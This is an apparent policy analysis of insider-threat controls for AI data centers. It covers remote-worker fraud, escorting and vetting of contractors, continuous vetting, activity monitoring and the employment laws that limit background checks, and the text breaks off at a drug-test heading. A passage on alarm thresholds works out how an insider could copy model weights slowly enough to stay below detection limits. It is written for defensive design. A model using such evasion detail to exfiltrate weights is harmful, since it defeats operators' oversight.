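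On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people and the seizure of about 187 devices. The indictment alleges that the group held jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 through 2025 and collected about $3 million (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). That sum is less than half a percent of the Treasury's figure for 2024 alone, so prosecutors have probably reached only a small part of the scheme.

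Contract jobs attract North Korean remote workers because they are often the easiest to get. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that John Allen Kurrle Jr., an employee of a defense contractor in Virginia who held a Top Secret clearance, let others apply for jobs in his name. They sent at least 88 applications and received nine offers between June and October 2025. One offer came from a California company with a generative AI project for the US military. The company noticed on a video call that the new engineer did not match Kurrle's age or appearance, and ended the job before any military work began. Kurrle says he did not know that North Korea was involved.

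The government's investigators may have judged the real Kurrle correctly, but their decision did not apply to the stranger using his name. Federal agencies have had the same problem. A Maryland man named Vong got a contractor's job on software for the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorized a government ID card for him. Someone in China did the work from March to July 2023, according to the Justice Department. In July 2026 an FBI official said the bureau had just found another North Korean working remotely for the federal government, as Seol (2026) reported for the South Korean news site iNews24. The official did not name the agency.

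Drug tests and fingerprints offer limited protection because a stand-in can provide them. Two of the Americans who pleaded guilty in November 2025 had taken drug tests on behalf of workers overseas, and the FBI warns that others have accepted money to give fingerprints. A nuclear-style check could therefore produce a complete and accurate file on the stand-in instead of the actual worker.

AI data centers are most exposed through remote administrators, because a person abroad can install firmware on a server in Texas but cannot replace its drives. The operator should require everyone in the top group, including agency employees, to come to the site before getting access. It should take their fingerprints itself, compare them with those used in the background check, and hand over the work laptop in person. It should repeat the identity check later, because somebody else could take over the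 account after the visit.

Screening out applicants whose names sound North Korean would be much less useful. The FBI warns that such filters are unreliable, block qualified applicants and may harm the people whose identities were stolen. It recommends combining several weak signals and having someone review them properly.

Most of these workers seem to want wages, though the FBI says they also steal data and extort employers. An intelligence service could use the same method to steal model weights. Its workers would not need to hold dozens of jobs at once, which is one of the habits that exposes the current workers.

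### Options for a visitor nobody has vetted

At two in the morning, the operator with the broken pump has four choices:

| Choice | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escort the visitor | Short physical repairs | The escort may not understand the work |
| Supervise a remote session | Diagnosing faults and changing settings | The supervisor may not understand the commands, and the session opens a network connection |
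| Accept vetting from another site | Engineers who serve many data centers | The other site may have made a mistake, or the visitor may be someone else |
| Wait | Faults that leave enough spare capacity | Lost computing time |

Operators can often wait for a vetted engineer. A training cluster can usually run without one rack over a weekend, and an operator that keeps a spare pump and trains its own staff to fit it can wait for the manufacturer's engineer. But if a hall is overheating, managers will be tempted to let in someone who hasn't been vetted. They should decide in advance which failures justify an urgent visit and who may approve one.

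For equipment that only one vendor can service, the operator could ask the vendor to name a few engineers and vet them before anything breaks. If each of four engineers had a 60 percent chance of being free on a given night, independently of the others, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one could come. Similarly, the Code of Federal Regulations requires outsiders who need frequent or extended unescorted access to a nuclear plant to go through the plant's full vetting, and their badges must mark them as non-employees.

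Accepting another site's vetting could make this cheaper, as the nuclear industry's shared database does for its contractors. A similar database for AI data centers would need to record only who vetted the engineer, which checks they made and when the results expire. It could leave out bank records and psychological tests, so a thief would learn less from it. The second site should compare fingerprints to confirm that the engineer who arrives is the one who was vetted.

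Someone who has been refused access should not be able to get in under escort. The nuclear industry's ban on such people covers escorted visits too. Without a similar ban, an AI company could reject a technician for stealing drives and then admit the same person a month later as a vendor's escorted engineer.

### What an escort must understand

At some sites, escorting mainly means keeping the visitor in view. Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, requires escorts to keep "positive visual control" of visitors, and a subcontractor may have to supply the escort. That may be enough for safety, which is the purpose of Fermilab's rule. A data center should not let a contractor escort its own workers into a hall with model weights, because one dishonest company could then supply both the visitor and the escort.

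The nuclear rules require more of escorts. When visitors do work, their escorts must be "generally knowledgeable" about it and report anything that could endanger the public. Escorts also need clearance to enter the area alone and a way to call security. Each plant sets its own limit on visitors per escort in its security plan, so the rules set no standard ratio for AI data centers to copy.

For the pump repair, the escort should know which panel the engineer needs to open, which parts will go in and come out, and whether the job requires a laptop. The escort can learn this from a work order that someone on the operator's staff has reviewed. If the engineer asks to plug into a different machine, the escort should stop the work and call that reviewer. The escort needs the authority to do this even when the hall is overheating and a manager is in a hurry.

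Escorts will mostly notice problems less serious than spying. The seven data-center owners and operators the Uptime Institute interviewed mostly reported policy violations. A good escort will often stop an engineer from taking a shortcut, such as propping open a door or borrowing a cable from the next rack.

Watching an engineer install firmware reveals almost nothing about what the firmware does. The vendor should therefore send the update in advance, so that the operator's own administrators can verify its digital signature and test it on an isolated machine. One of them can then install it with a colleague's approval. This removes the need to trust the vendor's visiting engineer, though the operator still has to trust the vendor's code.

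### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain sensitive Defense Department cloud systems. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft came up with a workaround to satisfy officials concerned about its foreign employees, and later won federal cloud business worth billions of dollars.

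In the arrangement ProPublica described, a foreign engineer worked out how to fix a problem and supplied the commands. A "digital escort", a US citizen with a security clearance, then entered them into the system. The engineer therefore had no direct access to the system but still decided which commands ran on it.

ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to judge the commands they were entering. A command that repairs a setting can also create a hidden account, and an escort who does not know the system will see only that the fault is fixed. The clearance reduced the risk that an escort would knowingly help a spy, but not the risk of doing so by accident.

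Microsoft said it also had an internal review called "Lockbox" to check whether requests were safe. Insight Global, which supplied escorts, said it assessed their technical skills and trained them (Dudley, 2025, *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers to Support Defense Department*). These measures may have caught some bad requests. ProPublica's reports describe a serious weakness but do not show that an engineer in China used it to steal or damage anything.

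Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's systems within days. ProPublica reported that Microsoft confirmed using similar escorts in another government cloud but would not say whether it would keep using escorts elsewhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review and wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems. Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen asked Hegseth for more information.

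In August, ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department. The plan did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China, although Microsoft had repeatedly said that it disclosed the arrangement. The department formally warned the company and called for an audit, but it did not rule out letting engineers in other countries keep working with escorts, according to ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (2025).

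In September the department banned its technology vendors from using staff based in China (Nextgov, *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, 2025). Congress put a similar ban into the defense authorization act that became law in December 2025 and extended it to other adversary countries.

The bans address a reasonable worry by making it harder for Chinese intelligence to put pressure on the engineers. But an escort who cannot understand a command is no better at judging it when the engineer is in India or Ohio instead of China. An AI regulator should require anyone who approves a remote command to be able to explain what it will do. The regulator should also make operators list every company that can connect to their systems and the countries where its staff work, because the Pentagon failed to notice Microsoft's arrangement under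 three presidents.

### Escorting or vetting 600 refit workers

A refit at the example site shows when vetting takes less work than escorting. All the assumptions here are invented:

- The refit lasts eight weeks, and all 600 temporary workers work eight hours a day, five days a week.
- Vetting one worker from scratch takes 12 hours of staff time. Updating another site's vetting takes three.
- An hour of escorting costs as much as an hour of vetting.

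Vetting everyone from scratch would take 7,200 hours. Escorting them, with one escort for every three workers, would take 64,000 hours, almost nine times as much.

A worker's break-even stay, in working days, is the number of vetting hours times the number of workers per escort, divided by the eight hours in a working day. With 12 hours of vetting and three workers per escort, it is 12 × 3 ÷ 8, or 4.5 days. If the worker starts before the vetting is finished and needs an escort for the first two weeks, the break-even point comes ten working days later.

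| Workers per escort | Escorts needed at once | Escort hours for the refit | Break-even: vetted before arrival | Break-even: escorted for the first two weeks | Break-even: vetting updated from another site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 64,000 | 4.5 days | 14.5 days | 1.1 days |
| 5 | 120 | 38,400 | 7.5 days | 17.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 10 | 60 | 19,200 | 15 days | 25 days | 3.8 days |

For workers who stay the full eight weeks, or 40 working days, vetting takes less work than escorting in every row. This result depends on how thorough the vetting is. If vetting took 40 hours per worker, the break-even point would be 15 days with three workers per escort but 50 days with ten, which is longer than the refit.

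Escorting in groups of three would also take more people than the 150 regular staff who may enter the machine halls alone, so the operator would have to hire and vet at least 50 more.

A mixed approach would work better if some workers came only briefly. Suppose 400 stay for all eight weeks and 200 specialists stay for three days each. Vetting the 400 would take 4,800 hours, and escorting the specialists in groups of three would take 1,600. The total of 6,400 hours is slightly less than vetting everyone would take, but the specialists could start immediately. If their visits were spread evenly over the refit, about 15 would be on site each day, and five escorts would be enough.

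These figures compare only the work involved and don't measure security. A vetted electrician alone behind a rack can still install a hidden device, and an escort watching ten people may not notice one being installed. If the operator has already removed the drives and disconnected the hall, it can accept that risk and search for devices afterward. If the electricians have to pass live racks on the way in, the operator should escort them along that route even after vetting them.

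## Checking people after access has been granted

A firmware administrator may hold the same keys for ten years, whereas refit workers leave after eight weeks. In that time the administrator could run up debts, start drinking heavily or be approached by a foreign intelligence service, and a check made at hiring would not reveal any of this.

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders roughly every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. If a Secret clearance holder hid an arrest, it would have stayed hidden for about five years on average.

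### How government continuous vetting works

Continuous vetting replaces periodic reinvestigations with automated record checks that run as long as the person holds a clearance. DCSA's service covers criminal records, terrorism watchlists, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, credit reports, public records such as bankruptcies, and the person's clearance status. GAO explains that agencies can add their own data and that certain dates or events prompt further investigation.

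Suppose police in Nevada arrest one of the eight cleared employees at the example site for fraud, and the record produces an alert. DCSA first validates the alert by checking that the record belongs to the employee and not to someone with a similar name. It also checks whether the government already knew about the arrest, because clearance holders must report their own arrests. The Performance Accountability Council counts an alert as "actionable" if the information is new. If the matter is serious, investigators collect court papers and may interview the employee. A government adjudicator, not the operator, then decides whether the employee keeps the clearance, under the same 13 guidelines as before.

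DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Agencies' requests for them had already fallen from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractors' employees must now submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Up-to-date questionnaires help investigators find people, according to Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors.

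A Top Secret reinvestigation normally included interviews, even if no record had changed. Investigators now do most of their interviewing after an alert, so they may take longer to discover a problem that is not yet in a database.

The system is also unfinished. Clearance holders are covered by an intermediate version, and the full version should follow in fiscal year 2028 if the delayed NBIS computer system is ready. The council rates the government's progress on managing risk "poor", mainly because of delays in improving continuous vetting.

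### Enrollment, alerts and contractors' complaints

By spring 2026, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the government's workforce, including military personnel and contractors. It already covered people in national security positions. Among public-trust staff whose jobs do not affect national security, enrollment rose from 35 to 54 percent in one quarter. The government aims to include everyone by September 2028.

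*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 of those enrolled work for contractors. ClearanceJobs reports 984,000 from the same meeting, so one of them probably swapped two digits. Contractors make up about a quarter of those enrolled, so the total must be close to four million.

If continuous vetting produced one new actionable alert per 100 people each quarter (an invented rate), the 150 people with sensitive access at the example site would produce six alerts a year. The twenty who can reach weights, keys or firmware would produce slightly less than one a year.

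The Department of Homeland Security reported more than 500,000 alerts of all kinds in one quarter. It classed 92 percent as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent as high, and took an average of 13 days to review each one. The department has roughly 260,000 employees, so it is probably counting every database match, however trivial. Still, about 10,000 of the alerts were high-risk. The 13-day average mostly reflects the low-risk alerts, so it gives little idea of how long the high-risk ones took.

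DCSA did not offer a comparable response time, and contractors complained about this on September 2, 2026, at a meeting of the industrial-security committee NISPPAC. LaToya Coleman of the defense contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. Contractors also wanted to know what kinds of alerts DCSA receives and whether it can tell which ones come from Rap Back. The number of alerts awaiting investigation had tripled that spring, so the delays may well get worse.

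An employee with an open alert can often keep working in a sensitive job but cannot transfer to another one. This is hard to defend on security grounds, because if the alert is serious, the employee should not have access in the current job either.

Contractors also asked DCSA to involve company security officers earlier. DCSA sometimes contacts employees directly and has had trouble reaching people, some of whom have changed jobs. A security officer would usually know where the employee is. DCSA said it was collecting more data on how it handles alerts.

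The dispute over sharing information predates this meeting. Federal News Network reported earlier that companies feared agencies would not pass on what they learned from continuous checks, while agencies wanted employees to be able to appeal if anyone used that information against them. An AI operator would share the companies' fear, because an employee cleared for the classified hall may also hold keys to the commercial weights. A licensing law that relied on government monitoring should set deadlines for warning the operator of an alert and for resolving it.

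### What an operator can do itself

An operator can't enroll staff in continuous vetting unless they do government work. It has four other ways to keep checking them.

Rap Back is the closest substitute for the criminal-record part. The FBI keeps a worker's fingerprints on file. If police later arrest the worker and submit new prints, the system matches the two sets and notifies the subscriber. DCSA extended enrollment beyond a pilot group in February, and cleared contractors are now joining in large numbers (DCSA, 2026). Rap Back misses arrests abroad, offenses for which police take no fingerprints, and anything that is not a crime. An arrest is also not a conviction, so a notice should lead to an inquiry before any decision about the worker.

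To subscribe to the FBI's Rap Back service, a data-center operator would need a federal statute, or a state statute approved under the 1972 law on FBI records, that authorizes fingerprint checks for these jobs. It would also need a government agency to submit the fingerprints and pass on the notices. If the operator used a state statute, the state would have to take part in Rap Back, and not all do. The statute should explicitly allow the FBI to keep the fingerprints and send later notices, since permission for a single check may not cover that. The operator would have to cancel the subscription when a worker left.

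Until such a law exists, operators can buy commercial monitoring of jail bookings and court records, within the limits of employment law. These services mostly search by name and date of birth, so they produce more false matches than fingerprint checks do, and their coverage varies by county.

Periodic rescreening can find debts and lawsuits as well as crimes, but only at the next check. The delay averages half the time between checks, so it is nine months at the longest interval in the SL5 draft (18 months) and 18 months on the three-year nuclear cycle.

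Behavioral observation makes supervisors and coworkers responsible for noticing and reporting worrying conduct. A coworker might notice that a technician has started staying late for no apparent reason, or keeps asking about a hall where they don't work. Coworkers can report such conduct before anything appears in court or bank records. At nuclear plants, everyone under observation must also watch others, and a worker who fails to report their own arrest can lose access for that alone, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile.

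Behavioral observation works well for a crew that shares a hall every day but badly for an administrator who works from home. The Code of Federal Regulations allows observation by video at some new reactors, but a weekly video call shows very little of a person's life. Observation can also miss a well-trained spy, who will take care to seem normal.

Activity monitoring records what people do on the operator's systems and flags departures from the usual pattern. A weight custodian might be flagged for reading files unrelated to an approved task, logging in at four in the morning or copying unusual amounts of data. The operator can also compare computer logs with door logs. If an administrator's account is active on a console inside the hall after the door logs show that they have left, someone else may be using the account. Unlike the other three methods, activity monitoring also works on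 AI agents.

Alarm thresholds affect how long a thief would need to copy a file undetected. If the system raises an alarm only when one account copies more than 10 gigabytes in a day, a thief copying 9 gigabytes a day could take a one-terabyte weight file in 112 days without setting it off. If the system also flagged anything over 50 gigabytes in 30 days, the theft would take about 20 months. Custodians whose jobs require moving large files would need exceptions, and a second person should approve each one. Administrators must also have no access to the logs that cover them.

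| Warning sign | Government continuous vetting | Rap Back | Periodic rescreening | Behavioral observation | Activity monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Yes, if it reaches US records | Yes, if police take fingerprints | At the next check | Only if someone mentions it | No |
| New debt | Yes | No | At the next credit check | Sometimes | No |
| Foreign travel | Yes, if border records show it | No | Only if the person discloses it | Often, if the person talks about it | Only a login from abroad |
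| Changed conduct | Only if it leaves a record | No | Perhaps, in an interview | Yes, if coworkers see the person often | Changes in working hours or computer use |
| Unusual copying | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes, on monitored systems |

Most of these methods look for a motive or a weakness, while activity monitoring can detect a theft in progress. An operator should probably set it up first, especially since it needs no access to government records. But it can't detect someone carrying a drive out in a bag, and it may not distinguish a custodian who is stealing weights from one who is moving them for work.

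### The NRC's offer to plants that join Rap Back

The security rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would let nuclear plants do some checks less often if they joined a government notification service such as Rap Back. A plant would join through a memorandum of understanding with the NRC. The rule was not final in early December.

| Check | Current rule | Proposal, without the service | Proposal, with the service |
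|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history, critical jobs | Every 3 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
| Criminal history, everyone else | Every 5 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
| Manager's review of who may enter vital areas | Every 31 days | Every 31 days | Every 6 months |

If the example site followed these rules, joining the service would cut its criminal-history rechecks from 33 a year under the current rule to 15.

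The longer interval for criminal checks is reasonable. Rap Back and a repeat fingerprint check both use the FBI's files, so the repeat check would add little beyond catching failed enrollments. The operator could find those more easily by comparing its staff list with its Rap Back subscriptions every month.

Reviewing the access list every six months instead of every month makes much less sense than the first change, because an arrest notice does not show who still needs to enter a vital area. A technician who moved to another job the day after a review could keep access to the old area for six months instead of one. An AI regulator could copy the first change but should keep the monthly review.

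The proposal would also end repeat credit checks, so a nuclear plant operator that joined Rap Back would learn of an arrest quickly but might never learn of a new debt.

### After an alert

The government has a formal sequence for clearance cases. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which grants some clearances of its own, the procedures run from suspension and written notice through a hearing, an examiner's recommendation and a review panel to a final decision by a senior official. eCFR's *Procedures* reserves hearings for cases that officials cannot first resolve in the person's favor. An operator needs something simpler that still includes the main steps:

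1. Suspend access. The operator should cut off badges, logins, remote sessions, emergency accounts and the power to approve other people's requests, all at once. Someone other than the suspended person must do this, since an administrator who runs the approval system could restore their own access.
2. Investigate. Security staff confirm that the alert concerns the right person, preserve the logs and review what the person has done in recent weeks.
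3. Hear the person. The employee should see the evidence, unless that would expose a source or a criminal inquiry, and have time to correct it. Pay should continue in the meantime.
4. Restore or revoke. A manager who did not raise the alarm should decide, and should record the reasons.
5. Tell other sites. Any site where the person has access needs to know about the suspension the same day, and it needs to hear just as quickly if the person is cleared.

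Not every alert justifies cutting off access. A private conversation is enough if a guard misses a credit-card payment. But if a custodian's account starts copying model weights without an approved task, the system should cut off its access automatically, without waiting for someone to find out why.

Between those extremes, the operator can reasonably be strict with its most sensitive staff. At the invented alert rate above, suspending any of the twenty after every new alert would lead to about 10 days of absence a year in total if reviews took 13 days, and 48 days if they took two months. Applying the same rule to all 150 would lead to 78 or 360 days. With two-month reviews, about one of the 150 would be absent at any given time, usually over something minor.

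When espionage is suspected, however, investigators may want the person's access left active, as they sometimes do with airport badges. The operator should decide in advance whom to call and how to quietly limit what the suspect can reach, for example by assigning them to other work.

### False alerts and fear of reporting

Few employees are thieves, so most alerts will concern honest people. A court record may belong to someone with the same name, or an identity thief may have run up a new debt. A large file transfer may be a legitimate migration that nobody told the security team about. If reviewers see dozens of false alarms for every real problem, they will start to close alerts without reading them properly. Employees who lose access over someone else's arrest will not trust the program afterward.

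Fear of reporting is probably the more serious danger. Suppose a custodian has gambled away their savings, and a stranger offers to pay the debt in return for a small favor. The operator badly needs to know. But if the custodian expects to be fired for admitting the debt, staying silent may seem safer, and the secret gives the stranger more power over them. Coworkers may also keep quiet, since few people want to end a friend's career over a suspicion. Some reports will also be malicious or reflect prejudice against a colleague with a foreign accent.

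One reply is that employees should face worse consequences for hiding a problem than for reporting it, as they do under the nuclear rule on unreported arrests. But this only helps if employees believe they will be treated better for reporting. The government tries to reassure clearance holders, for instance by stating in its adjudicative guidelines that mental health counseling alone cannot count against them, but many still worry about seeking it.

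A stronger reply is to separate access from employment. The operator could promise that employees who report a debt, a drinking problem or an approach by a stranger will keep their pay and move to less sensitive work during a review. US aviation has a comparable arrangement. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a confidential NASA program within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. A dishonest employee could abuse the promise by confessing to something small, but would still lose access during the review.

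Reports about a coworker should go to a trained reviewer, not straight to the coworker's manager, who may hold a grudge or be part of the problem. Reports should describe conduct, such as trying a locked door, rather than a feeling that someone is disloyal. A report alone should rarely justify revoking access.

The operator can also measure whether people are afraid to report their own problems. The Performance Accountability Council separates alerts about issues that someone had already reported from alerts about issues new to the government. A data center with Rap Back could do the same with arrests. If employees reported eight of the last ten themselves, they would seem to trust the program. If they reported only two, the operator should assume that they are hiding other problems, including ones that don't appear in any database.

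## What employment law lets a private employer check

Employment law limits how an operator may look into someone's arrests, debts, health and private life, at hiring and later. Most of these limits control when the operator may run a check, whether the person must consent and what the person gets to see, while few forbid a check outright. Federal law sets minimum limits, and states such as California and Illinois add many of their own.

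A license condition would remove some of these limits. Several laws make an exception for checks that another law requires, and a specific federal duty overrides any state law that makes the duty impossible to carry out. A vague duty to "take reasonable steps to vet staff" would override very little, because an operator could comply with it while obeying every state limit.

### Reports from screening companies

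The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 applies when an employer buys a report from a consumer reporting agency, a company that collects information about people and sells it. The Act covers reports on criminal records and job histories as well as credit.

Before ordering a background report, the operator must tell the person that it plans to do so, in a document that contains nothing else, and get written permission. It may hand over that document together with other hiring papers, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, a guide for California employers. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the operator must send them a copy and a summary of their rights, then give them enough time to dispute errors, commonly five business days. It must then send a final notice naming the agency that supplied the report. The same steps apply to rescreening,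 because the law also covers promotion and dismissal.

An employer that willfully breaks these rules can owe each person between $100 and $1,000, even if that person can't prove a loss. California's appeals courts disagree about whether someone who suffered no harm can sue, according to the employment law firm Littler.

The FCRA's national-security exception lets federal agencies delay some notices, but private companies cannot use it. They have a different exception for outside investigations of suspected misconduct or of compliance with the law. Under that exception, the operator does not have to give advance notice or get consent. If it acts on the findings, it only has to give the person a summary. An operator could argue that vetting under a license is a compliance investigation, but relying on that argument for routine hiring would be risky.

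### California's stricter law

Many AI labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies as well. It covers reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Federal law has special rules for "investigative" reports based on interviews, but the California act covers this information from any source, as Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) explains. An ordinary criminal-record report on a technician therefore falls under the act.

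Under California Civil Code section 1786.16, the operator's separate notice must name the agency conducting the investigation and describe the investigation's nature and scope. The person must agree in writing. The form must also have a box the person can check to request a copy of the report, which the operator must then send within three business days of receiving the report. These duties do not apply when the operator already suspects the person of wrongdoing.

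Repeat checks are harder in California than under federal law, where one permission can cover a person's whole employment. The findings in a 2019 California bill noted this difference, but the bill did not become law. A cautious employer gets a new signature for every report. In the leanest arrangement for the example site, that would mean about 41 sets of forms a year for the top group. Commercial monitoring of court records fits the act even less well, because it is unclear when one report ends and the next begins.

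The act also limits what an agency may report. According to the current text from Counsel Stack, a legal database, an agency must leave out convictions if more than seven years have passed since the case ended or the person left prison or parole. It must also leave out medical debt and most other damaging information more than seven years old. If a neighbor says an applicant is dishonest, the agency generally must confirm this with someone else who has direct knowledge, unless the neighbor is the best possible source.

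An operator that breaks any of these rules owes the person their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Tina Parsonage, a Walmart sales associate, sued because the company's notice listed six agencies instead of the one that prepared her report. Walmart had hired her anyway, and the trial court ruled that she could not sue without an injury. The California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Associates, Inc* (2026), holding that she could seek the $10,000 without showing any further harm. *No Actual Harm Required* (Maatman, Riley and colleagues, 2026) reports that another panel had reached the same conclusion two weeks earlier in *Yeh v. Barrington Pacific*, a tenant-screening case.

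If the example site were in California and used a defective form for all 150 people with unescorted access, it could owe $1.5 million plus legal fees. To reach that total, each person would have to sue individually, because the $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions.

The California Civil Code's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* is much less strict about checks that an employer does itself. In-house investigators may call references or look into foreign business ties without the notice and consent required for an agency report. If they collect public records of arrests, convictions, lawsuits, tax liens or judgments, they must send the person copies within seven days. The person can waive this right, but the employer must still provide a copy if the records lead it to reject them.

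Sharing vetting between operators could be more difficult. The act treats anyone who collects and supplies these reports for "fees or dues" as a reporting agency, so a trade association that ran a vetting database for AI operators might have to let workers see their own files. An AI regulator could probably run the database more easily, because the act exempts government agencies that keep records mainly for licensing.

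### Whether the act blocks counterintelligence checks

Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that the California act in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. Tom Lyons is a former CIA employee and co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage. He objects that a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A copy of the assessment could show a spy what the company had noticed and which part of a cover story had failed.

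This worry is reasonable, but the claim is too broad. The act lets an agency withhold most of its confidential sources unless the person sues. A large lab can use in-house investigators, and an employer with a specific suspicion does not have to give notice. Lyons gives no example of a company that abandoned a check because of the act. The problem is more serious for a smaller operator that cannot afford its own investigators. Even in-house findings may not stay secret, because California's general privacy law lets employees of large businesses request much of the personal information held about them.

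Supporters of disclosure argue that background reports are often wrong. When California's legislature strengthened the act, it reasoned that automatically giving people copies of their reports protects them best, because identity theft can go unnoticed for years. Parsonage said her own report wrongly described a driving offense as involving a commercial vehicle. In April, the National Consumer Law Center told Congress it opposed a bill that would end punitive damages under the FCRA and cap class-action damages at $500,000, partly because agencies wrongly label innocent people as criminals (NCLC 2026). Consumer Watchdog, which supported the tenants in *Yeh*, welcomed the ruling that Californians can enforce their privacy rights without proving a separate injury.

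Disclosure may matter even more for counterintelligence findings. An engineer with a common Chinese name could be mistaken for a member of a Chinese talent-recruitment program. The engineer may be the only person who knows the match is wrong, but can't correct it without seeing the finding.

Lyons wants Congress to override the California act and let technology companies check their employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. Just Security favors a narrower override, covering only defined sensitive AI jobs and only the state procedures that interfere with vetting. Its other option, in which the government only gives labs a recommendation, would probably leave the act intact, since the government would not be selling reports. But a rejected employee might learn even less than under an override.

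A narrow override seems the better choice if it comes with an appeal. The operator could withhold only the counterintelligence findings, and the employee would still receive the criminal and credit records. An independent reviewer would see the whole file and hear the employee's side. Congress could limit the override to staff who can reach weights, keys or firmware, which would cover twenty people at the example site. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals.

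### Criminal records

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars an employer from treating applicants with similar criminal records differently because of race. A criminal-record rule that applies to everyone can also violate Title VII if it excludes more people of one race and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. Lawyers call this disparate impact.

In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) advised employers to consider how serious a crime was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, and to let applicants explain. The government has since moved away from this approach. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and that September the EEOC closed most of its pending disparate-impact charges. The EEOC announced that it voted on October 28, 2026, to rescind the 2012 guidance with immediate effect.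 It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

A ban on everyone with a criminal record would still be risky because the disparate-impact rule is in the statute and workers can sue without the EEOC's help. Lawyers warned in Law360's *3 Things To Know If EEOC Ditches Criminal History Guidance*, published before the vote, that the change would not end the legal risk. The EEOC was never likely to bring many of these cases anyway, since it filed only about 97 substantive lawsuits on all subjects in fiscal year 2026 (Littler, 2026).

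Fair-chance laws often constrain employers more than Title VII does. In California, most employers with at least five employees may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. To withdraw the offer over a conviction, they must assess how the conviction relates to the job and give the applicant at least five business days to respond. San Francisco also bars employers from considering most convictions more than seven years old, according to Carlton Fields' *Consideration of Criminal History in Employment Decisions*.

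The California law exempts jobs for which another law requires a criminal check, so a federal license condition requiring one could exempt an operator's jobs. A separate federal law also makes government contractors wait until they have made a conditional offer before asking about criminal history, but it exempts jobs with access to classified information or sensitive national-security duties.

### Credit history

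Federal law lets employers use credit reports if they follow the FCRA steps. About a dozen states are stricter. California forbids employers to use credit reports except for certain jobs, including managerial jobs and those with access to trade secrets. The employer's notice must name the exception it relies on, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

A weight custodian almost certainly has access to trade secrets. A hall technician probably does too if dead drives hold readable checkpoints, but an operator that encrypts the drives may lose its legal reason to check the technician's credit. California also allows credit checks when a law requires the information, so a license condition that explicitly required them would make them legal whether or not the employee has access to trade secrets.

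Federal bankruptcy law also bars private employers from firing someone solely because they went bankrupt. Most courts have held that the rule does not protect job applicants. An operator that finds a bankruptcy during rescreening could still ask about unexplained debts or move the employee to less sensitive work, but it should have reasons beyond the bankruptcy.

### Polygraphs

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie-detector test. The federal government can test some contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes, including at the Defense Department, but the company cannot. The eight employees cleared for the classified hall could face a government test, but the custodians of the commercial weights could not.

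Companies whose main business is security may test applicants for jobs guarding facilities that are important to public safety or national security. The regulations mention power plants and water supplies, but it is unclear whether an AI data center would qualify. An operator that employs its own guards could not use this exception, because its main business is computing.

An operator may also request a polygraph after a specific loss, such as a stolen drive. The employee must have had access to the drive, and the operator must reasonably suspect the employee and explain why in writing. The operator cannot fire the employee over the result, or for refusing the test, without other evidence. California forbids private employers to require a polygraph even in these cases.

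A general duty to vet staff would not change these rules. Congress would have to amend the polygraph act or have the government test the few people whose access justified a test.

### Psychological tests

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids medical examinations before a job offer. After a conditional offer, an employer may require one if everyone entering the same kind of job takes it. Once someone is working, the employer needs a reason connected to the job to require an examination.

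A personality test can count as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a rental company used 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory to help decide which employees to promote. The company said it was measuring work-related traits and that no psychologist had interpreted the results. A federal appeals court ruled against it because the test was designed, at least in part, to reveal mental illness. A test that measured only honesty or preferences might have been lawful.

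The ruling matters because nuclear plants require psychological assessments. An employer accused of violating the ADA can defend itself by showing that another federal law required what it did. An AI operator that voluntarily copied the nuclear assessment would not have that defense.

The ADA also limits the "Private SF-86" that Thiergart and colleagues propose. The government's SF-86 asks about mental health and alcohol treatment, and an operator that asked an applicant those questions before making an offer would probably break the law. The operator should leave them out of the first form and ask them later only if the job justifies it.

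### Drug tests and off-duty cannabis

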